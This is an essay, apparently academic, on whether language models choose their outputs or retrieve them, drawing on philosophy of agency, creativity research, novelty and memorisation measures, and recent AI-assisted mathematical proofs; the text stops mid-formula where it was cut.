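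By comparison, a language model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, occupies about 10¹² bits. It can't contain a prepared reply to every conversation, so it must handle most of them with methods that also work for conversations nobody wrote down. Choi makes a similar point about the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room. A judge could ask the room to multiply any two numbers, and a finite rulebook can't list infinitely many answers, so it has to contain a method of multiplication.

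A system can compute answers it hasn't stored without choosing them. An electronic circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers gives the right answer for about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs without storing any of the sums, and nobody thinks it chooses them. Choi says a system "knows" a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs it can produce grows without limit. The adding circuit doesn't meet that definition, because handling longer numbers takes more hardware. A general procedure for multiplication does meet it, but like the circuit, it doesn't select its answers in pursuit of a goal.

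The calculation therefore rules out a complete lookup table but not recombination or rule-following. It also does not show whether a particular reply was retrieved, because a model far too small to store every conversation can still store a novel, as Llama 3.1 70B did with *Harry Potter*.

Block argues that a behavioural definition of intelligence has to hold for any machine that could logically exist, so his machine counts against such a definition even though it would be impossible to build. Someone could add the condition that an intelligent system must not need exponentially more resources as conversations get longer. Block answers that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adds it concedes his point. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects his conclusion and argues that the character of the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not that of its processes.

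But List needs behaviour only as evidence of agency, not to define it, and evidence can be good without being infallible. Because the table could not be built, a long, sensible conversation is strong evidence that the system is doing more than looking up whole replies.

### Whether Block's machine passes the third condition

If Dennett's definition is taken literally, Block's machine seems to be an intentional system, because we can predict what it will type by ascribing beliefs and desires to Aunt Bertha. List can deny that the machine is an agent, and causal control is the natural place to look for a difference between it and an agent.

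Suppose the machine turns down every offer of a flight, and people explain this by Bertha's fear of flying. Each refusal comes from its own entry in the table, so an engineer who changes one entry changes one reply in one conversation, and the machine still refuses everywhere else. It has no single stored fear that the engineer could remove. Its refusals are consistent because the programmers had one character in mind. Judged this way, the machine fails the third condition, because the states that made the difference were the programmers'.

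A defender of the machine could use List's own method to resist this. One belief can be physically realised in many ways, so perhaps Bertha's fear consists in being at any of the vast number of places in the table from which she talks like someone afraid of flying. The machine would then refuse the ticket at any other place in that group and accept it at a place outside the group, so both counterfactuals would be true.

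McDermott also argues that humans need not write the table, because a computer could in principle convert a program that models a mind into an equivalent table. Anyone willing to credit the program with mental states should then, he argues, credit the table with them too. He suspects that people find the machine obviously stupid because they think about the simple lookup routine and overlook the table.

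The two counterfactuals alone don't seem to settle whether Block's original machine chooses. A better reason to exclude it is that it doesn't evaluate its options, which is the second step of an intentional explanation. The programmers did all the evaluating before the judge typed anything. List can use this as evidence against ascribing choice to the machine, but it concerns how the machine works and where its entries came from, so a supporter of the second view who wants to exclude the machine can't look only at behaviour.

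Language models differ from the table in that each weight can contribute to a huge number of replies, so changing a few weights can alter what the model does across many conversations. This makes it possible for a model to have one state that controls a whole range of actions, though it doesn't show that any model has one.

### The thermostat and the chess program

List excludes thermostats from the systems that choose because a switch that closes below a set temperature explains everything a thermostat does, and does so more simply than beliefs, desires and choices. A thermostat can still be described as believing that the room is at 17°C, wanting it to be at 20°C and choosing to turn on the heating. It also appears to satisfy the two counterfactuals, since the heating would have stayed off with the target set to 15°C, and would turn on with a target of 20°C on another cold day.

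The chess program is harder to exclude. It scores each permitted move and plays the highest-scoring one, which fits the minimal definition of choice. List replies that we could equally describe the program as following a rule that assigns one next position to each board position.

This reply looks weak. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so writing the rule out in full would produce another table too large to build. The rule can be shortened to "play the move with the highest score", but that brings back the comparison between moves. List concedes in a footnote that if stating the rule requires the program's scoring function, the explanation may still rely on the language of choice. He would do better to rely on his view that agency comes in degrees. The chess program could then have a very narrow form of agency, with a single goal and no options beyond the legal moves.

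List says that ascribing choice may be warranted if a system is so complex that other explanations are impractical. But whether an explanation is practical depends on who is explaining. If researchers learned to explain a language model's circuits as easily as a thermostat's switch, the model itself would not have changed. List can consistently reply that the model would keep whatever capacities it had and only the evidence for them would weaken. But then some of today's evidence for choice may reflect how poorly people understand the models.

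### Evidence that would count against choice

List doesn't accept predictability as evidence against choice. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink because they know what he likes, and he still chooses it. He also doesn't think that acting only when prompted counts against a model's agency, which might be dormant between prompts, like a hibernating animal's.

Unstable answers are more damaging. List acknowledges that inconsistent replies to different users or prompts would count against ascribing beliefs to a model. He cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict, but who regard this as largely an empirical question. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) ascribes agency to a system to the extent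 that it adapts robustly to a range of environments in pursuit of coherent goals. Ward notes that language models can instead respond to irrelevant features of a prompt, and finds the overall evidence inconclusive. If adding a blank line to a request changed the recommendation from train to plane, the model would be responding to the blank line rather than to the traveller's budget.

The failure of either counterfactual would also count against the claim that the model chose. The travel agent might still recommend the train after researchers removed its goal of saving money, or it might keep the goal but recommend an expensive flight in a closely similar case. Supporters of this view would also have to give up the claim if a description of the model without goals explained its behaviour equally well and more simply.

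The travel agent may be repeating the most common advice rather than choosing. Researchers could compare the two explanations by finding a traveller whom the common advice would serve badly, such as someone whose local station has closed. If the model still recommends the train, retrieval is the better explanation. Some researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness to quantify comparisons like this.

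One failure would not prove that a model never chooses, since List allows for degrees of agency. But supporters of the view have to state the model's goals before they see the results. Otherwise they could explain away the effect of the blank line by attributing to the model a desire to recommend planes after blank lines, and no behaviour could count against the view.

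## The view that choosing among learned patterns is still choosing

Supporters of the third view think a model can choose the train and repeat common advice at the same time, so they reject the assumption behind tests that try to tell the two apart. A doctor who prescribes a standard drug has usually recalled it from medical school, and nobody concludes that the doctor didn't choose it. If people choose from what they remember, tracing a model's answer to its training data does not show that the model didn't choose it.

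But the doctor must do more than recall, or reciting the alphabet would also be choosing. Research on creativity and expert decisions helps explain what else the doctor must do, although much of it is older than language models.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She considers it part of ordinary intelligence, which relies on everyday abilities such as memory and self-criticism, and she distinguishes three kinds of creativity.

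Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the example of William Harvey describing the heart as a pump.

Exploratory creativity means working within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finding something its rules already allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) repeats her example of Charles Dickens, who described Scrooge by putting seven adjectives in front of "sinner", which English grammar had always permitted.

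Transformational creativity changes the rules. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, for example, had to drop the constraint that all organic molecules are open strings of carbon atoms to propose that benzene was a ring. Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, because even a trivial rule change makes something newly possible.

She also separates two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (historically creative) if, as far as we know, nobody has had it before. Boden's example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* but compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The child's idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first.

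This distinction is harder to apply to a language model. A model trained on *Macbeth* has processed the image, even if it cannot reproduce the line. Whether the image counts as new depends on whether "new" means absent from the model's training text or from its weights. Neither kind of novelty would show that the model chose the image, since even the girl may have said the first thing that came into her head.

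### What a recombining system could reach

Computers can produce endless new combinations of ideas, but according to Boden, it is difficult to prune them so that most of those left are interesting. In 2009 she considered combinational creativity the hardest of the three types of creativity for computers, because no program had an adult's knowledge. JAPE, one of the best programs of the time, made punning riddles (a murderer with fibre is a "cereal killer"). It needed a network of more than 30,000 units and explicit rules for which words suited each type of joke. Language models now have far more knowledge than JAPE had, but this does not guarantee that they select well.

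A system that has learned the rules of a style can also explore that style. David Cope's program Emmy composed mazurkas in the style of Chopin, and they changed the mind of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought such a program couldn't do this.

Whether recombination can produce transformation depends on what is recombined. Karl Sims wrote a program that evolved images by randomly altering the small programs that drew them, sometimes placing one whole program inside another. Because it recombined the rules for making pictures, it often produced images that looked nothing like their ancestors. However, it could not keep to a new style, because the next change might disrupt that style.

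So a recombining system could in principle reach all three kinds, though transformation is the least certain. Sims's program generated radically new pictures, but a person selected which ones would breed the next generation, because Sims didn't know which visual properties the program should favour.

### How fireground commanders decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have taken more than one course of action.

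At 127 of these points, or 81%, the commander recognised the situation as typical and took the typical action. Commanders compared options at 18 points, or just under 12%. Eight of those 18 came from a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain, where officers mostly decided in groups. At the remaining 11 points, the situation was unfamiliar and the commanders had to devise an option.

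These figures rely on officers' memories, and the researchers did not formally measure whether different coders would classify the decisions the same way. But the interviewers probed first for deliberate comparison and looked for other descriptions only when they found none, so they probably missed few comparisons that officers remembered.

The commanders did not feel that they were making decisions. Often they couldn't name an alternative, and the interviewers had to suggest one. If choosing always meant comparing several options, as in the minimal definition, experienced commanders would hardly ever choose. It seems more sensible to widen the definition to include checking a single option against what the situation requires.

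Commanders imagined carrying out the typical response mainly when they doubted that it would fit, and then used it, modified it or rejected it. In one incident, a semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging from the supports of a sign. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens at the front. She was face down, and he realised that turning her over would endanger her and his crew, and that fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. He rejected the harness, and then a rescue strap that had the same drawbacks. Finally he thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens easily from behind, and called for it. This took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side.

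The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a rope would have been better, but it hadn't occurred to him. His memory limited the options he could consider, but he rejected the first two because of how this particular woman was hanging.

### Rejecting a retrieved option

The overpass rescue suggests that we can test for choice among learned patterns by checking whether a system can reject a pattern it has retrieved when there is good reason to. Klein and colleagues did not propose this as a test of choice.

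The criterion has to concern what the system can do, even if it doesn't do it every time. Commanders reported no conscious evaluation for most of the 127 typical decisions. On this view, a commander who uses the harness without consciously evaluating it still chooses it if he would have rejected it for a victim who was face down.

A model that recommends the train to a traveller whose local station has closed fails the criterion. Recommending the bus could still be a stored response to closed stations. To pass, the model must have had the train as a candidate and dropped it because of the closure. Researchers can look for failures by altering familiar problems so that the remembered answer is wrong, but to confirm a success they would also need evidence of how the model reached its answer.

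Some simple programs also satisfy the criterion. A spellchecker can generate corrections and discard those that aren't in its dictionary, but it has only one ground for rejecting a word. The commander, by contrast, considered the danger to his crew and the strain on the woman's back, and he gave up on finding a new way to use the strap because he couldn't think of one simple enough to guide his crew through. If agency comes in degrees, as List holds, the range of reasons that can make a system drop an option is a plausible way to measure it.

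Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a model cannot assess its own answers in the required sense, because only the people who receive its output judge it correct or incorrect. Fenoglio also holds that a speaker can make a commitment only if it belongs to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction what it says, and that no behavioural evidence could show that a model does. This may explain accountability well, but it seems too demanding a standard for choice. A fox that sniffs poisoned bait and leaves it has rejected the bait, although nobody can hold the fox to account.

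### Gaut's agency requirement

The philosopher Berys Gaut argues that only agents can make creative things. A snowflake, a sunset or a pattern of dunes can be new and beautiful, but none of them is creative, because no agent made them. Gaut also says that someone who accidentally knocks paint onto a canvas and produces a lovely picture is not being creative.

These cases lack what Gaut calls "flair". Helliwell's *Can AI Create with flair?* summarises flair as four conditions, each ruling out a different case.

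| What the maker needs | Case this excludes |
|---|---|
| A relevant purpose | Someone spills paint and gets a beautiful picture by luck |
| Some understanding or skill | Someone mechanically tries every possible combination |
| Judgement in applying any rules | Someone paints by numbers |
| An ability to evaluate the work | A chimpanzee keeps adding paint until a trainer takes the picture away |

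The chimpanzee case is the closest to the criterion of rejecting a retrieved option. The animal produces brushstrokes and the trainer decides when there are enough, much as a person selected the images in Sims's program. (Helliwell notes reports of chimpanzees that refuse to continue once a painting is finished, so Gaut may be underrating them.)

Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, also argue that something is creative only if the right kind of process produced it. They point out that we praise people when we call them creative, and that people don't deserve praise for things they aren't responsible for.

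Gaut doubts that computers can be creative because he accepts Searle's argument that they can't understand, so this part of his case is only as strong as the Chinese room argument. His demand for evaluation is more useful as a test, because researchers who disagree about Searle can still investigate whether a system discards its own poor work. Gaut could insist, though, that real evaluation requires understanding too.

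### Creativity without agency

Currie and Turner (2023), in *Creativity Without Agency*, accept that evolution has no intentions but argue that it is creative anyway. They find all three of Boden's kinds of creativity in it: combination, as when a horse and a donkey produce a mule; exploration, as mutation and selection try out the possible forms of a species; and transformation, as when the evolution of many-celled organisms made much larger bodies possible. Nobody can sensibly praise evolution for this, but Currie and Turner think we lose little by giving up praise, because the results keep much of the value people attach to creative work.

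They may be right about creativity, but their argument doesn't help show that models choose. If a process without goals can be creative, a model's creativity is no evidence that it has goals. Gaut's position doesn't help either, because we could call a model creative only after showing that it had a purpose and evaluated its work. Expert readers' admiration for a model's story therefore doesn't settle whether the model chose it.

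Natural selection also eliminates forms that do badly, but this doesn't meet the criterion of rejecting options, because it happens only after organisms have failed to survive or reproduce, and evolution isn't trying to achieve anything. The commander rejected the harness before anyone used it, because he was trying to get the woman down safely.

### Both sides applied to language models

In *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026), Pearson, Dennis and Cheong divide recent writers into those who deny that generative AI is creative and those who revise the concept to accommodate it. Some who deny it credit the programmers and prompt writers instead. Pearson and colleagues reply that neither group can foresee what a large model will produce, so neither can have intended it.

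Pearson and colleagues build their own account on a comparison by the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan. When someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the harmony is no accident, even though the guitar has no intentions. Langland-Hassan thinks that training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and that experience tunes a songwriter. Pearson and colleagues object that a single success could be a fluke. They define creativity as an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and in a goal-directed way. They count repeated performance and adapting to obstacles as evidence of this ability, and they don't require conscious intention.

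Repeated performance is weak evidence of choice, because a tuned guitar also performs repeatedly. Adapting to obstacles is better evidence. Pearson and colleagues give the example of a model that revises a story after a user complains that it isn't creative, but there the user had already rejected the first version. Stronger evidence would be a model that abandoned a hackneyed plot before anyone complained, but kept the same plot for a user who wanted a parody.

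Helliwell argues that AI can meet Gaut's conditions if skill without understanding is enough. Her example of evaluation is an image generator in which one neural network produces images and another scores how plausibly each could belong to the training set. Training then adjusts the first network's weights to raise its scores. This is a form of evaluation, but the standard is resemblance to earlier images, and developers normally use the scoring network only during training. Helliwell concludes that AI could have flair without being an agent. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, similarly consider agents built on language models creative when judged by their outputs but lacking in key respects when judged by the underlying process.

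Helliwell also discusses a closer parallel to Klein's commanders, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One network suggests promising moves from what it has learned, another evaluates board positions, and a search simulates how the game might continue. AlphaGo can therefore reject a move its training suggested if the simulated game goes badly, although winning is its only goal. A language model without such a search would have to reject options within its activations or in text it writes before answering.

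## Can a text be shown to be new?

A model is unlikely to have retrieved a text that is absent from its training data, so researchers testing whether models do more than repeat their training data often begin by measuring novelty. They compare a text with a stated body of earlier writing, called a corpus, and the measures differ mainly in what counts as a match.

### Counting word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the corpus.

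For example, "Take the early train because the bus from the harbour is slow" has 12 words and therefore 12 − 5 + 1 = 8 five-word sequences. The first is "take the early train because" and the last is "from the harbour is slow". Suppose the corpus contains the phrase "because the bus from the harbour", which includes two of these sequences, but none of the other six. The sentence's five-word novelty is then 6/8, or 75%.

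The share of a text's word sequences that are new depends heavily on their length. Almost all individual words have appeared before, while almost all 50-word sequences are new, so a score means little without a comparison with human writing. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) made this comparison for small models. In one test, 2% to 3% of the models' two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in human text, but the models' sequences of more than six words were new more often than people's.

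Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found the reverse in Pythia-12B, a larger model with public training data. Its ten-token sequences were new 93% of the time, compared with 98% in human text, while its two-token sequences were new slightly more often than people's. Many of the copied passages were software licences and standard lines of code, which programmers also copy.

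Even suitable human text for comparison is hard to find. A quarter of the documents that the corpus's compilers set aside for testing shared a 50-token sequence with the training data. Merrill and colleagues therefore used human text written after the corpus was complete.

Their results are also a reason not to treat novelty as a sign of choice. When they lowered the temperature to 0, so that the decoder always took the most probable token, Pythia's ten-token novelty fell from 93% to 69%. The model's weights were the same, so some of the novelty came from random sampling. Raising the temperature makes the text more novel without giving the model better reasons for what it writes.

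### The Creativity Index

N-gram novelty covers one length at a time. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combined several lengths in a measure they call the Creativity Index. For each minimum length L, they calculate the share of words that lie outside every matching sequence of L or more words:

uniq(x, L) = (words of x in no matching sequence of length L or more) / (all words of x)

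The index adds up these shares for L from 5 to 12:

Creativity Index(x) = uniq(x, 5) + uniq(x, 6) + … + uniq(x, 12)

In the harbour sentence, the matching phrase covers 6 of the 12 words. The share is therefore 0.5 for L = 5 and L = 6. No matching sequence has seven or more words, so the share is 1 for the other six values of L. The index is 2 × 0.5 + 6 × 1 = 7, out of a maximum of 8. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests for language models, divides the sum by 8, which would give 0.875.

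Lu and colleagues searched 900 million web documents for matches to text by professional writers and by models. The writers scored 66.2% higher on average. Instructions such as "be bold and creative" did not significantly change ChatGPT's score. Training on human preferences, which developers use to make models more helpful and safer, lowered models' scores by an average of 30.1%.

A text that is already in the corpus scores zero, even if it was original when it was written. The researchers therefore removed copies and quotations of older human texts from the corpus before scoring those texts. Classic literature then scored 21.6% higher than young adult fiction, but part of the reason may be that modern web pages rarely contain older English.

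The index also works better for some kinds of writing than for others. A different group (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* that it separated stories by people (average score 0.72) from stories by models (0.53), but gave almost the same score to unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems (0.76 and 0.75). The researchers had labelled all the human stories creative and all the machine stories uncreative, so the index may have detected who wrote a story rather than how creative it was. The choice of lengths also matters, since using 5 to 7 instead of 5 to 11 could change the gap between two sets of texts by a factor of two.

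### Comparing meanings

A model that turns "the train is cheaper than the plane" into "flying costs more than going by rail" has changed the words but kept the idea. Word matching would call the result new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, instead define novelty as the distance in meaning from the closest training document:

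novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

Here y is the model's output, C is the training corpus and d is a document in it. The embedding φ turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If the closest document has a cosine of 0.9, the output's novelty is 0.1, however different the other documents are.

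Comparing every output closely with every document would take too long, so the researchers work in three stages:

1. Retrieval: a fast search finds the 100 training passages closest in meaning to the output.
2. Reranking: a more precise program divides the output and those passages into chunks of 50 to 500 tokens, and finds the best match for each chunk of the output.
3. Calibration: the researchers divide the similarity scores by the median score of comparable human text that was not in the training data.

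A calibrated score of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as human writing is, and a lower score means it is more novel. The third stage is necessary because even human text that is definitely not in the corpus resembles something in it.

Davydov and colleagues applied this method to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. They found reuse over much longer passages than word matching had shown. SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued a human document, but both families stayed closer to their training data when they wrote without a prompt. Correct solutions to math problems were less novel than correct answers to general questions, probably because there are fewer ways to write them. The smaller SmolLM2 models produced more novel text than the larger ones, as Merrill and colleagues had found with Pythia.

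Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following requests, made the models' answers more novel. For example, the untuned SmolLM2's answer that swallowing gum "is not harmful" scored 4.88, while the tuned version's answer that gum can block the digestive system scored 0.51. Lower scores mean more novel answers. The researchers counted both answers as correct, but the test's answer is that gum passes through the digestive system, so the more novel answer is arguably the worse one.

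Some of this gain may be retrieval from the instruction examples, because the researchers searched only the data from the first stage of training. When asked how many people were in its family, the tuned model answered that it was an AI and had no personal experiences. That answer scored 0.52, although instruction tuning teaches models to give this kind of answer.

The finding also seems to conflict with the 30.1% fall in the Creativity Index after training on human preferences. The two groups used different models, tasks and corpora, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The fall was only 8.9% when Lu, Sclar and colleagues also counted close paraphrases as matches. One possible explanation is that tuning makes a model rely on stock phrases while moving the content of its answers further from any one training document.

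### Novelty and expert judgement

Nonsense scores well on all these measures, because few people have written it before. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how far n-gram novelty agrees with the judgement of good readers. Twenty-six professional writers read passages by people and by models, and gave 8,618 ratings of individual expressions. They judged whether each expression made sense on its own, suited its context and seemed original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

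Among the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, about 91% of the ratings were not "creative". This is weak evidence against the measure, because the writers found only about 7% of all expressions original. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty roughly doubled the odds of a creative rating. But about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a reader praised for showing emotional distance.

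In text by the open models, more novel expressions were less likely to suit their context, while human text showed no such pattern. GPT-5 wrote of "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a highly novel phrase that a writer judged didn't work in the passage. If a model chose new wording because it suited the story, we would expect novel expressions to suit their context more often, although a model could also choose badly.

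Newer automatic measures have not solved the problem. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by models. The Creativity Index correlated with human ratings of creativity at only 0.07, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. They also asked a language model to judge the stories without telling it who had written them. It gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity, whereas human ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

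Even a measure that matched readers' judgments wouldn't show that a model chose its words, because a creative result doesn't have to come from an agent.

### Retraining a model without the texts it had completed

All these measures compare a finished text with a corpus. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) instead changed the training data and observed what the model could still produce.

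The researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave it the first 25 tokens of each training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly when it always output the most probable token. It did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers deleted those 50-token texts from the training data, trained a new model from scratch and gave it the same prompts.

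The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted texts word for word. The researchers then repeated the experiment with stricter filters, which also deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter sequence with one of the texts.

| What the filter deleted | Deleted texts the new model still completed |
|---|---|
| Exact copies of the 50-token texts | 40.1% |
| Any stretch sharing 20 tokens in a row | 8.0% |
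| Any stretch sharing 10 tokens in a row | 2.6% |
| Any stretch sharing 5 tokens in a row | 1.1% |

The results were similar for models with between about 300 million and 2.8 billion weights.

Many of the surviving texts had near-copies in the data. One quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages quoted with small differences, such as "where in" for "wherein". Another came from a website that sells essays and uses the same advertisement for every title. Liu and colleagues searched for near-copies of a few randomly selected texts and found them for every one.

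With the strictest filter, most of the survivors were simple patterns, such as the alphabet or the ten times table. A more interesting one was a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office. Given Washington and the start of Adams's entry, the model correctly added Jefferson and Madison with their dates, although no five consecutive tokens from the list remained in the training data. It had presumably learned the dates from text with different wording and fitted them into the prompt's format, which would be a very modest kind of recombination.

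Finding a text in a model's training data doesn't prove that the model recalled that passage. In the experiment, the first model's original training data contained all 151,598 texts, but the second model produced 40% of them after training on filtered data that didn't include the exact passages. The lack of an exact match doesn't prove invention either, because the second model had rebuilt those texts from near-copies or continued an obvious pattern.

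The researchers deliberately made the second problem worse. They took recent texts that were almost certainly absent from the training data of several existing models and created as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, random tokens replaced about half of the original ones. After brief training on such copies, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could complete one of the texts word for word. A search for long matching sequences would not have found this text in the data.

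Liu and colleagues judged none of the surviving texts to be creative generalisation. This is weak evidence about what models can invent, because their models were small and they tested only texts that a model had already repeated from its training data. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, predictable texts are easier to memorise. They are also easier to complete without memorisation, so memorisation and prediction are hardest to tell apart for the texts that models reproduce most readily.

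### Undisclosed training data

Developers of the leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't properly calculate these measures for the models people use most. Saakyan and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 in a small follow-up study, but could only estimate the n-gram novelty of the models' text. Even when a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recover a complete list of training documents from them.

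Lu and colleagues tried to work around this for GPT-4. They asked three open-weight models to continue 150,000 sentences and used the output as the corpus, assuming that models with similar training repeat similar patterns. Human novelists scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4 against this corpus. But the comparison measures how much GPT-4 resembles other models, so a passage that only GPT-4 had memorised would still look new.

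Outsiders can find matches for a leading model's text but can't establish that there are none. The model may have trained on a sentence that appears on a public web page, but even a sentence that no search finds may still come from a private collection, a licensed book or the examples used in later training. For mathematical proofs, the date a problem was solved provides some independent evidence. The detailed findings come from open models with at most 12 billion weights for Pythia and 1.7 billion for SmolLM, and nobody outside the leading companies can check whether they hold for much larger models.

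### What a high novelty score supports

Suppose, despite these difficulties, that a model's travel plan is far from everything in its training data. People who think models only sample and retrieve would have to give up the claim that the model retrieved this plan as a whole. They could keep the rest of their view, since Bender's definition of a stochastic parrot already allows for new text.

For those who follow List, the score rules out one alternative to explaining the plan by the model's goals, namely that the model repeated a stored plan. It doesn't show that the model had a goal or that the goal made a difference to the plan.

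The score is least useful to people who think that choosing among learned patterns is still choosing. They care whether the model could have rejected the plan for a good reason, which the score doesn't measure.

### What a better test would need

A better test of retrieval would measure how much a particular training text affected an output. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) describes such a test, called counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without the text. Suppose models complete a passage correctly 90% of the time if they trained on it and 10% of the time if they didn't. The difference of 80 percentage points is strong evidence of memorisation. If the figures were 90% and 88%, training on the passage would have had little effect.

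Even this measure can mislead if researchers remove only the exact text. The model had learned the Sixth Amendment from other pages, so it could complete the passage without the deleted copy, and the measure would count that as generalisation. Researchers would have to remove paraphrases and near-copies too, and the table shows how much the result depends on how similar a text must be before they remove it. They would also need access to everything the model trained on, including instruction-tuning examples.

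Retraining takes a lot of computation. A single training run of the model with 1.6 billion weights took the equivalent of about eight days on one high-end AI chip, and the leading models are far larger. Researchers can estimate the effect from models trained on different data, but accurate estimates are hard to get.

Testing for choice would need a further step. Once researchers had good evidence that a travel plan was new, they could change the traveller's circumstances and check, over many runs, whether the new parts of the plan changed accordingly.

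## What AI-written proofs show about retrieval

Outsiders can't search the training data of the leading models, but they can often find out whether anyone had solved a mathematical problem before a model did. If nobody had written down a full solution, the model can't have recalled one. A proof also has to be correct, so unusual text isn't enough to pass this test, though it can be enough for text-based measures of novelty. But the test works only if the problem was unsolved, and even then the model may have recalled every part of the solution separately.

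### Problems that someone had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that in October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke credited OpenAI's GPT-5 with results on ten problems that the site "listed as open". Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems.

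Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. According to The Decoder, "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search for mathematics that other people had done. Bloom could correct the claim quickly because he knew what "open" meant on his site and GPT-5 had pointed to the papers. If it had presented the arguments without their sources, the mistake might have taken longer to correct.

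Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price made a similar mistake at Christmas. They had used GPT-5.2 on Problem 333, and Barreto posted what they believed was the first fully autonomous solution of an Erdős problem by a language model. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. In January the pair obtained a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

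Quanta Magazine also reports a more systematic attempt, in which a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems marked as open. The team solved four of them and found forgotten solutions to nine more. These forgotten solutions are a good reason to distrust the word "open" when a problem is obscure, but a much weaker one when hundreds of specialists have worked on a problem for decades and would have noticed a solution.

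Many AI-written proofs now come in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new, so it would also accept a correct version of Erdős's 1977 argument. To find out whether a proof is new, people still have to search the literature, which leaves out unpublished work. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had privately obtained important results about fluid equations in August 2026. OpenAI began its search on the related Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September. To establish that a model had no solution to draw on, a developer would have to check private drafts and conversations as well as published papers.

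### Proofs that nobody could have stored

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published the disproof with comments from nine mathematicians. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* lists Bloom among them. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have given the wrong answer. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The proof also supplied a method, and Bloom and three colleagues then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

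A larger result followed in November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his blog post about it *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocking an old criticism of language models (Aaronson, 2026). Bender's definition of a parrot already allowed for new text, but its word "haphazardly" is harder to defend when a computer has checked every step of the proof.

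Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. Both proofs show that a quantity called the permanent of an n × n matrix can't be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with n. They establish different minimum numbers of operations, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives as:

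Anthropic: exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

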